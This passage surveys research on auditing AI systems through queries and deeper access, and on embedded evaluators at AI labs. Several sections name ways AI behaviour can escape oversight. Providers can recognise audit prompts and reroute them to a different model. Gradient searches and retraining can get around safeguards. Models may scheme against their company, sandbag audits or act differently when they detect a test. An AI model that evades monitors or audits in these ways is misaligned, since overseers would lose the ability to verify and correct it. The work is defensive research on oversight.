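The formula depends only on how many people are queried from each group, so it makes no difference which people the auditor picks. A random sample restricts the provider as much as the most sophisticated strategy that takes the same numbers from each group. The auditor can still narrow the range by dividing the queries differently between groups. With 100 queries for groups of 300 and 700 people, sampling 10% of each leaves a range of 1.8, while using all 100 on the smaller group reduces it to 1.67. That would be a poor way to measure the gap, though, because the auditor would have no answers for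 the larger group.

The result also applies to an auditor who doesn't know what type of model the provider uses. That auditor can't rule out any combination of answers, so the version space contains all of them. An auditor therefore has to know the model family to do better than random sampling, but knowing it may not be enough.

Real models usually can't produce every possible combination of answers. Godinot and colleagues tested how much this limit on capacity matters with four types of model: linear models, perceptrons (a simple kind of neural network), decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried 500 configurations in total on three datasets, covering students' exam results, COMPAS defendants and incomes.

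The researchers measured each configuration's capacity and manipulability. Capacity was how well the configuration could learn labels assigned by coin flips, which have no pattern and can only be memorised. Manipulability was the range of gaps still possible after an audit of a random 10% of the data, averaged over 15 audits.

Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. On the exam and income data, the most flexible models were almost as manipulable as possible, so the audit barely limited what the provider could do afterwards. The effect was smaller on the COMPAS data, where no model's capacity exceeded 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

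An honest provider might never choose one of those models, because on the two larger datasets, the configurations that predicted new cases best had fairly low capacity and manipulability close to zero. But a dishonest provider could choose a more manipulable configuration, and in ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset, this reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

A provider that knows the audit queries in advance can also train a flexible model to answer them acceptably while pursuing any other aim on the rest. The provider would then pass the audit without altering the model's answers or switching models.

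### How much a gap can grow after an audit

*Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how far a provider could widen the gap after an audit, even if the auditor chose the best possible queries. Like the previous theorem, this result assumes that the provider's model can give any combination of answers outside the audit set.

To widen the gap, the provider can approve people from the favoured group whom it previously rejected, or reject people from the other group whom it previously approved. Let N be the total number of people in these two categories. Each query fixes the answer for one person, so an auditor with a budget of B queries leaves at least N − B of them free to change. Changing one answer widens the gap by at least 1/s, where s is the size of the larger group. The provider can therefore increase the gap by at least:

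(N − B) / s

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and approves 50% of one and 45% of the other, a gap of 5 percentage points. N is 950, the sum of the 500 rejected applicants in the first group and the 450 approved applicants in the second. After an audit with 200 queries, the lender can increase the gap by (950 − 200)/1,000, or 75 points, to 80. To keep the increase below 5 points, the auditor would need to query more than 900 of the 2,000 applicants.

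Even these figures apply only to an auditor lucky or well informed enough to spend every query on someone whose answer could widen the gap. A real auditor doesn't know who those people are before seeing the answers.

Such an audit set would also give a badly distorted picture of the system, because it would contain only rejected people from the favoured group and approved people from the other. Verma and colleagues therefore consider an auditor who must also measure the original gap to within a tolerance a. If half the queries go to each group, the increase is at least:

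(N − (B/2) × (1 + original gap + a)) / s

In the example, with a tolerance of 5 points, at most 110 of the 200 queries can go to people whose answers would widen the gap. The provider can then increase the gap by 84 points instead of 75. So an audit set that estimates the gap more accurately may do less to stop the provider from changing it later.

Verma and colleagues tested the bounds on data about students, borrowers and COMPAS defendants by searching for the most biased model that still agreed with the audited answers. The increases in bias were well below the bounds. With simple linear models on the COMPAS data, the provider could hardly widen the gap once the auditor had queried more than about 50 people. The bounds therefore indicate what an unrestricted provider could do, but can greatly overstate the risk from a provider known to use a simple model.

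### How well the assumptions fit language models

The results about altered answers depend on the provider recognising the auditor. A language model's provider can see which account sent a query, and an API audit often consists of thousands of similar prompts. Some fairness tests are easy to spot from the text alone. When asked, the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested could usually spot such tests, at least for one type of ranking request, so a provider could use a model to flag them.

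The provider could then send flagged queries to a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers companies that offer access to an open-weight model but may secretly run something else. It warns that a dishonest company could detect unusual audit queries and send only those to the advertised model. An auditor who uses ordinary accounts and realistic prompts is harder to recognise, so the single-source result applies most directly to announced audits.

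The results about later changes depend on how freely the provider can change some answers while keeping others fixed. Godinot and colleagues tested only small models on tables of data, but language models are likely to be at least as hard to audit, because the provider controls the software around the model as well as the model itself. It could store the audited prompts with their original answers, return those answers whenever someone repeats a prompt, and use a new model for everything else. The whole system could then combine any audited answers with any later behaviour, even if no single model could.

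A language model also accepts a practically unlimited number of prompts. The formula by Godinot and colleagues involves the share of possible inputs that the auditor has queried, which is close to zero for a chatbot. In the worst case, an audit would put almost no limit on the gap after a switch. The theorem describes a provider who deliberately picks the most extreme model available, so it doesn't imply that a routine update is likely to create an enormous gap.

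The assumption that fits worst is that the provider must keep giving the same answers to audited queries. If an auditor repeats a query to a language model and gets a different answer, the cause may be chance, a routine update or an attempt to evade the audit. To tell chance from a real change, the auditor has to compare how often each answer occurs before and after. Suppose a model used to say "yes" to one application half the time and now says it 60% of the time. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, the auditor would need about 385 answers to that one query from before the change and 385 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

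## Checking that audited answers match the deployed system

A provider that recognises an audit can return false answers, and an auditor can't detect this from the answers alone. To confirm whether the tested system is the one people use, the auditor needs a check that the provider can't anticipate or control. The remedies below differ mainly in what the auditor must already know and how much the provider must cooperate.

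### Check queries with known answers

An auditor can include some queries whose true answers it already has, for example because it sent the same inputs earlier through an ordinary customer account. If the provider gives a different answer during the audit, it has probably altered that answer. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues give the chance of catching at least one alteration as:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

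Here n is the size of the audit set, m is the number of answers the provider alters, and k is the number of check queries. The factor q is the chance that the provider cannot distinguish a check query from other queries. If the provider recognizes a check query, it does not alter the answer.

In the earlier lending example, the lender hid an excess gap of 1 percentage point by altering 2 answers out of 400. If the audit set contains 20 check queries and the lender can't recognise any of them (q = 1), the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. To hide an excess of 10 points, the lender must alter 20 answers, and the same check queries would then catch it 64% of the time. But if the smaller group has only 40 people, the lender can hide those 10 points by altering 4 answers, and the chance of detection falls to 18%.

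More check queries help detect manipulation, but the auditor needs a reliable reference answer for each one. If people supply these by labelling the inputs, an ordinary error by the system looks like manipulation. A language model's answers vary by chance, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of manipulation.

### A second source of answers

Often the auditor can see how the system treats the public but can't match those decisions exactly to the answers from an official audit interface. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues developed the two-source model for this situation:

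1. Send queries to the official interface and compare the groups' selection rates.
2. Collect decisions from a source that shows the provider's real behaviour, such as its public website.
3. Use a rule, called a proxy, to predict from each public decision what the official interface should return.
4. Count the mismatches. If there are more than the proxy's own errors can plausibly explain, conclude that the provider is manipulating the audit.

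For a hiring tool, the official interface might have a field for gender while the public form accepts only a résumé. As a proxy for gender, the researchers used the last letter of the first name, which gave the right answer for 94.2% of the French names they used. With 127 cross-checks, the proxy's errors alone would produce about 7 mismatches. More than 12 would be suspicious, because an honest provider would exceed that number less than 5% of the time.

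They tested the method on the simulated provider described earlier, which changed 32% of women's negative answers to positive. With 127 cross-checks out of a budget of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. About 340 cross-checks raised the detection rate to 100% but left fewer queries for measuring the gap. The paper's formula gives nearly 100% even for 127 cross-checks, so the 70% figure is a rough guide at best.

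The auditor must estimate the proxy's error rate from independent data, such as a census. A provider that supplies the data can make the proxy look less accurate than it is. Suppose the provider's manipulation produces 20 mismatches in the 127 cross-checks, which is above the limit of 12. If the auditor estimates a 15% error rate from the provider's data, the limit rises to 26 and the provider passes. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider with this influence can always hide its manipulation.

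The method also fails if the provider recognises the auditor on the public website and alters the answers there too. Auditors can make themselves harder to recognise by changing their IP addresses and behaving like ordinary users. With chatbots, auditors may find many mismatches even when the provider is honest, because the same model can behave differently through an API and in the chat product.

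### Private knowledge of plausible answers

An auditor with no second source may still know roughly what the right answers are. In the method that Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proposed in 2025, the auditor tests the system on a private set of cases with correct labels, and measures both the gap between groups and the share of answers that disagree with the labels. A provider that alters answers to look fair will usually make more errors, so the auditor treats an error rate above a set limit as a sign of manipulation.

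Suppose the audit set has 100 people from each of two groups. The deployed system gets 20 of the 200 answers wrong, and the auditor allows up to 30 errors. The provider can alter ten answers without exceeding the limit, even if every change adds an error. If all ten changes are in one group, they hide 10 percentage points of the gap between the groups. A stricter limit would allow fewer changes, but it could also flag an honest provider whose system is slightly less accurate than expected.

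The researchers tested this with employment data from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. Across the datasets, simulated providers could change the measured gap by 10 to 20 points, which was usually enough to hide it completely. When the task was to recognise smiling, the amount a provider could hide undetected fell to zero as the audit set grew. Good models make few errors on this easy task, so the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, providers could still hide part of the gap from an auditor with 5,000 labelled examples.

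The labels must also show a gap themselves. If they don't, the provider can bring its answers closer to equality without moving away from the labels. The auditor must keep the labels secret, because a provider that knows them can choose answers that pass both tests.

### Hiding the audit set in a larger one

Cryptography can prevent the provider from learning which answers matter. Private information retrieval is a way to fetch an entry from a database without revealing which entry it is. The person asking sends an encrypted request, the server combines it with the whole database, and only that person can decrypt the result. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues built an audit on this technique:

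1. The auditor and provider agree on a large candidate set of inputs.
2. The provider records its system's answer to every input and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which would expose any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor privately picks a random audit set from the candidates, adds some check queries, and retrieves only those answers.
4. The auditor measures the gap and compares the check queries with their known answers.

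Since the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will retrieve, it has to make the whole candidate set look fair. The researchers calculated the effect on real datasets, using candidate sets twice the size of the audit sets. They assumed that the provider wanted to hide half of its gap and that a check query had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The table compares an ordinary audit with a hidden one when the auditor has 50 check queries.

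| Data and groups compared | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is small, but a doubled 1.5% is still very low.

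The figures for hidden audits also assume a cautious provider that removes its entire gap across the candidate set. With the COMPAS data, a provider could instead alter just 78 answers to bring the gap down to the limit. Altering 78 of the 2,778 candidates is the same share as altering 39 of the 1,389 audited cases, so check queries would catch the provider no more often than in an ordinary audit. However, because the audit set is chosen at random, the provider would have only about an even chance of passing the fairness test.

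Retrieval itself takes little time. With a 128 KiB database, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, each retrieval took about 1 millisecond after setup. With 8 GiB it took 3.6 seconds. The provider must also run its system on every candidate, which is the larger burden.

Because the provider also knows the candidate set, it could still answer fairly on those inputs and unfairly on all others. Sending encrypted queries to the model itself would remove the need for a shared list, but Godinot and colleagues think this takes too much computation for most uses.

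### Pooling answers from many auditors

A provider may recognise queries from one regulator's account more easily than queries from dozens of hospitals, employers and civil society groups. These organisations can pool their counts without sharing sensitive records, as described earlier.

However, some auditors may report false counts to help the provider. In a simulated audit by Biswas and colleagues, two dishonest participants among 20 honest ones moved the estimated gap from 23 points to within the 5-point tolerance. Discarding unusual counts isn't a good solution, because it would also exclude counts from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

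Auditopus runs the audit in rounds of 300 queries per auditor and compares each auditor's new counts with its earlier ones. An honest auditor draws from the same collection of cases each time, so its proportions should stay similar, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its counts to cancel what the others report. If an auditor's new counts differ from its earlier pattern by S standard deviations, the others multiply them by 1/(1 + S)². A difference of one standard deviation leaves a quarter of the weight, and a difference of eight, the maximum score, leaves about 1%.

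Biswas and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, which identified people's occupations from biographies and treated men and women differently. They ran audits with 20 honest auditors and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. The unfair model passed 97% of the time without a defence, but only 3% of the time with Auditopus. The passes under Auditopus all came from the case with the smallest true gap, 6.3 points, where a slight error can change the verdict.

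An auditor who reports false but steady proportions from the first round would be harder to catch. Such an auditor can't adjust its reports in response to the others' counts, but a provider that knows its own gap could suggest which way to lie. The method also assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditors' queries from ordinary traffic. If the provider recognises them all and alters its answers, honest auditors will accurately count the altered answers, and Auditopus will accept those counts.

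### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A provider could instead prove that a particular model produced an answer. It would first publish a digest of the model's weights, a short code that would change if the weights did. With each answer, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check, without seeing the weights, that the model matching the digest produced that answer.

For an audit, the proofs must also cover the answers ordinary users receive. Otherwise, the provider could use the committed model for the auditor and another for everyone else. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, Franzese and colleagues address this by certifying fairness on the data a system receives in use. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed a protocol for audits that reveal neither the model nor the data.

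All of this requires the provider to build the proofs into its service and bear the cost. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the computation is still heavy for large language models. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues describe cryptographic approaches as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted.

Trusted hardware is an option with less overhead. Some processors have a sealed area that can certify which software and model weights are running inside it. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced total output by less than 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

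The provider still has to install the hardware and offer the certificates, and the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone must also publish a digest of the correct weights, and the surrounding software must be open to inspection. A certificate that covers only the model would not reveal a change to the system prompt or to a filter outside the sealed area.

### Testing which model an interface serves

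Even without cooperation, an auditor can use statistical tests to check whether an interface serves the advertised model. This matters most for open-weight models, which many companies run and sell access to. A company can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models without documenting where they send customers' requests.

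Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. The models that Cai and colleagues tested usually identified their family correctly, but not their size or whether they were compressed, and a system prompt could make them give a false name. Requiring a service's answers to be identical to those of a reference copy doesn't work either. Even with randomness turned off, none of the commercial services tested exactly matched the researchers' own copies of two models on a set of 100 prompts, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

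The auditor can instead compare many answers from the interface with many from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test of this kind:

1. Choose about 25 prompts, such as fragments of Wikipedia articles to continue.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the interface and ten from the trusted copy, with the same settings.
3. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
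4. Add the average match within each set of answers, and subtract twice the average match between the sets.
5. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate. If the original result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

If two answers from the same source match at 30 positions on average, but two answers from different sources match at 24, the result is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24, or 12. For identical models, it would be close to zero.

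With about 250 answers from each source, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of five models with a median power of 77.4%. (Watermarking adds a hidden statistical pattern to a model's text.) In the summer of 2024, the researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses that accept requests for a model, at less than $1 per audit. Answers from 11 of the endpoints differed from those of the Llama weights Meta had released.

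Cai and colleagues found that the same test was much weaker at detecting some substitutions. It detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, often at or below its 5% false-alarm rate. It could detect the 8-bit version of a larger model when that version supplied all the answers, but not when it supplied only 20% of them. A provider can also evade the test, as described earlier, by recognising the test prompts and rerouting them.

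*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* presents a test designed to be harder to recognise. The auditor sends each prompt to the interface only once, and the prompts can look like ordinary requests. The auditor also runs each prompt many times on the trusted copy, then uses that copy to score all the answers, including the interface's, by how unlikely the advertised model is to produce their words. The auditor then records where the interface's answer ranks among the others.

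If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. If the interface's answers keep ranking among the most unexpected, something has changed. In experiments with the same number of queries, this test had more power than Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test. The experiments included compressed and retrained models, and models with a hidden system prompt that weakened their safeguards.

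The number of queries also depends on how often the provider makes the substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates it as:

ln(1/h) / (s × r)

For a 95% chance of detecting a substitute model, an auditor needs about 3/(s × r) queries, where s is the share of requests that go to the substitute and r is the chance that one of its answers gives it away. When a 4-bit version of a small Qwen model handled 10% of requests, a prompt that allowed very varied answers revealed it 42% of the time, which gives 3/(0.1 × 0.42), or about 72 queries. A prompt with more predictable answers was of little use because it revealed the substitute only 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%. Even 72 queries with the better prompt may be too few for a firm verdict, because an honest service will also produce some suspicious answers.

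A failed test doesn't show what the provider has changed or why. Cai and colleagues note that differences in software can make an honest provider fail. Fingerprinting compares the answers with those of many known models to find the closest match, but *Real Money, Fake Models* treats a match as supporting evidence, not proof.

### Detecting silent changes

Auditors don't have trusted copies of closed models, but they can compare an interface's current answers with its earlier ones. This is worthwhile even when the provider is honest, because accidents can change a system's answers. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The same year, altered system prompts caused three incidents with the chatbot Grok on X.

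Repeating a full set of tests every hour would be expensive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. Even a small change to the model can break the tie. The method has three steps:

1. Turn randomness down as far as possible and send many very short prompts three times each. Keep five that produce more than one first token.
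2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each token appears.
3. Later, send each prompt three more times, 15 queries in total, and compare the results with the record.

If a prompt originally produces "yes" and "no" equally often, an unchanged model will still give the same token three times in a row 25% of the time. One prompt therefore isn't enough to show that the model has changed. With five such prompts, the chance that an unchanged model repeats a token three times on every one is 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

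In tests, the method detected known changes in nine open-weight models with an AUC of 0.9, at a cost equivalent to $2.20 a year for hourly checks. At that price, the next-best black-box method scored 0.61, not much better than guessing. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a model-hosting company, confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

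The researchers found suitable prompts for only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. For two others, they couldn't see the first token because the provider hid the model's reasoning. A provider that wanted to evade the check could also recognise the odd, very short prompts and keep sending them to the old model.

With grey-box access, an auditor can track token probabilities directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) average these probabilities over repeated requests for a single token. Their method detected changes as small as one step of further training and cost about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. But many providers don't reveal the probabilities. Of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four, including Anthropic's, gave none.

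A new system prompt changes the text the model receives, so it can alter the answers even to test prompts unrelated to its subject, but a filter may affect only the requests it blocks. If a provider weakens its filter on weapons questions, a monitor that sends random words will probably detect no difference. To detect the change, the auditor needs to repeat requests close to the filter's boundary and compare how often they get through. The auditor should also send them through the product people use, because the provider may change the chat product's filters or instructions without changing the API.

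## What access beyond queries adds

An auditor who repeats the same queries over time may notice that a chatbot now answers requests it used to refuse, but the answers don't show whether the provider weakened a filter, rewrote the system prompt or retrained the model. To find out, the auditor needs access beyond queries. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits in general need such access. At that time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than query them and read summary documents.

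### The case against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues first argue that an AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors therefore pick the ones that seem relevant, and their choices shape the result. This is the best-supported part of the argument because the proofs about hidden triggers described earlier support it.

Queries also test a whole system at once, which can hide how much its safety depends on one part. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40% of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 95% of those answers, so users get harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. A second model with no filter would get the same audit result if it gave harmful answers to 2% of the same requests. But if people learn to get around the filter, the first system's failure rate could rise to 40%. An auditor who could switch the filter off would see this in advance.

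Explanations based on queries are often unreliable too, and the experiments on SHAP and on models' stated reasoning mostly support this. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased.

Finally, a harmful answer doesn't show what to fix. If an auditor reports 50 prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, the provider can train the chatbot to refuse them, but a reworded version may still work. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which retraining a language model on a few harmful examples undid almost all of its safety training. Not knowing what to fix matters more to the provider than to a regulator, who may only need to know that the system broke a rule.

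### What each kind of access allows

**Output probabilities** show how close a model came to complying with a request it refused. Suppose a chatbot refuses two versions of a dangerous request. The probabilities might show that the chance of a reply beginning with "Sure" is one in a million for the first version and one in 500 for the second, so the auditor can keep revising the second to look for a version the chatbot will answer. Without the probabilities, the auditor would have to send the second version 500 times, on average, to see one such reply.

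**Gradients** make the search faster. Suppose an auditor adds 20 tokens to a dangerous request and wants the combination most likely to make the model comply. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change one of the 20. A single gradient calculation roughly ranks them all, so the auditor can test the few hundred most promising, keep the best and repeat.

The resulting attacks often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues think black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them. An outside auditor can get part of the benefit by transferring attacks from an open-weight model. Researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

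**Activations** can show whether a model represents a piece of information. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Queries can only produce examples of its answers. With access to activations, the auditor can train a classifier on them to distinguish conversations with conservative users from those with liberal users. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no basis for treating the two groups differently. That failure is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of similar answers, though a better classifier might succeed. Even if a classifier can distinguish the groups, the model may still treat them alike.

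An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly to look for failures without finding an input that causes them. It is reassuring if the model still behaves well, but if it misbehaves, the auditor has to consider whether any real input could produce the same internal state.

**Retraining** tests whether a dangerous ability is missing or suppressed. If a chatbot refuses to write malicious software, the auditor can train it on a few examples of compliance and then measure how well its code works. This test matters most when the provider lets customers retrain the model or plans to publish its weights, because outsiders could do the same.

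**Documents and data** show how a provider built a system. An auditor with the training data can search it for the test questions instead of inferring from the scores that the model has memorised them. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. If the auditor learns that the people who labelled the data came from an unrepresentative group, they know which biases to test for. The provider's own test results show which risks it has not yet examined. But an auditor who has only documents can't check them against the system's behaviour.

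Because these kinds of access support such different conclusions, Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had.

### Whether today's internal tools find more

An auditor who has the whole model can still send it queries, so more access allows more almost by definition. Casper and colleagues also argue, more strongly, that white-box audits are more useful for finding problems even in a system that the public will only query. Whether they are depends on the tools, and the later evidence is mixed.

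In AuditBench, the test with planted behaviours, the three best black-box tools all did better overall than any white-box tool. But in AISI's sandbagging audit, the most useful method was retraining, which requires white-box access. Unlike methods that depend on interpreting activations, retraining doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internal workings. The auditor trains the model and measures its score again.

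That interpretation is still difficult. Casper and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the methods were imperfect and that extending thorough analysis beyond simple tasks was an open problem. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2026, say it is unclear whether current methods can handle the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle poorly. They also warn that partial understanding can create false confidence. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a probe detects half of the deceptive models and never gives a false alarm. If the probe finds nothing in a model, the chance that the model is deceptive falls only from 10% to about 5%.

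A team with limited time could even do worse with more tools, if it spends hours on a weak one instead of questioning the model. None of this justifies limiting auditors to a chat window, because the best black-box tools in AuditBench needed control over the format of the model's input, which ordinary customers don't have.

### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Some in the industry have argued that auditors don't need deeper access. While lobbying the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

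The claim is strongest for performance in the narrow sense. A neural network's code describes how to run the calculations, while the weights hold what it has learned, so a few thousand test questions measure accuracy better than reading the code does. But Google compared queries only with source code, not with retraining a model or searching its training data, and auditors often want to know about more than performance.

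Providers mainly worry that deeper access could expose their models and trade secrets. A leaked model could also harm the public, because whoever obtained it could train away its safeguards. Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses.

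Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can use white-box methods without taking a copy of the model. In what they call de facto white-box access, the auditor sends instructions to an interface, which runs them on the provider's computers and returns the results. OpenAI already offered a limited version of this when it let customers retrain GPT-3.5 through an API. The provider could also give auditors unrestricted access to a mock model and mock data. The auditors would develop their tests there, then submit the tests to be run on the real model and data.

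The interface has to limit what it returns, because some results reveal the weights. In a simple layer of a neural network, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. An auditor who saw the inputs and the weighted sums for 1,000 suitable examples would have a million equations and could solve for every weight. Sharing a small subset of the weights might do less damage. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that providers should be able to object to specific requests and have someone else settle the dispute. They consider it an open problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure.

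Auditors can have more freedom if they work on the provider's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditing offers a legal model. Financial auditors sign confidentiality agreements and are trained to handle sensitive information, and US law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues are less sure that AI companies could enforce such rules on visiting auditors as firmly as on their own employees without outside legal support.

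Cost is harder to avoid. Choosing the settings to retrain a model can take weeks or months of testing, although a provider can save the auditor much of that work by sharing its code. Querying a model at scale is also expensive. METR, a nonprofit, says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens. This lets it run tests it might not otherwise afford, but also makes it partly dependent on the companies it evaluates.

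### Evaluators inside the companies

On-site access has moved quickly from proposal to practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies used themselves and that outsiders can't query.

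Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the final version of a model, shortly before release, isn't enough:

- A model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
- The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.
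- The model may recognise the test.

Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the agents that breached Hugging Face, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so and cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge.

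According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with conditions in an open letter published on September 18. The signatories, who included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked for the same access as a company's internal assessors, contact with its board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities.

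GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* three days later. The paper recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising urgent problems.

Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-person METR team has company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

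OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets only what it has agreed with OpenAI for a particular assessment. METR's first assessment, for example, covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Within that run, METR can sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), read training and monitoring records, and set its own priorities.

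Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company, which Apollo calls subversion. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a provider must be able to make with confidence. The table adds the kind of evidence an evaluator would need to check each one.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
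|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data and records of what earned rewards |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | Unreleased models and the computing power to test them |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of how the company's staff and systems use it |
| Monitoring would detect reasoning about subversion | The model's raw reasoning and the monitoring system itself |

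Queries provide direct evidence about only the second claim, and only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. The other claims concern events inside the company, so even a perfect set of queries to the released model couldn't settle them.

### Whether embedded evaluators can stay independent

In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need access to people. In his view, a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But he worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with a company's staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

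Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These problems weaken Amodei's comparison with banking, where the supervisors work for a regulator. They are reasons to give evaluators legal backing or more staff, but they don't show that evaluators would learn more from outside the company.

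Working inside a company may also affect the tests. Krywko describes research by Transluce, published in August 2026, in which models received the same tasks from users with different apparent identities. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be employees of AI companies. An embedded evaluator who used a staff account could therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Reading records of real use would avoid this problem, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, points out that sampling past conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

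### What evaluators learn and what they can publish

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how much private evidence can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 20, 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They worked only from the internal version of the August report, under terms set before METR had employee-like access.

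The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. But the internal version contained examples that the public one left out, which convinced the reviewers that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. Someone querying Claude could not have discovered this, because the weakness was in the company's oversight of the model. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

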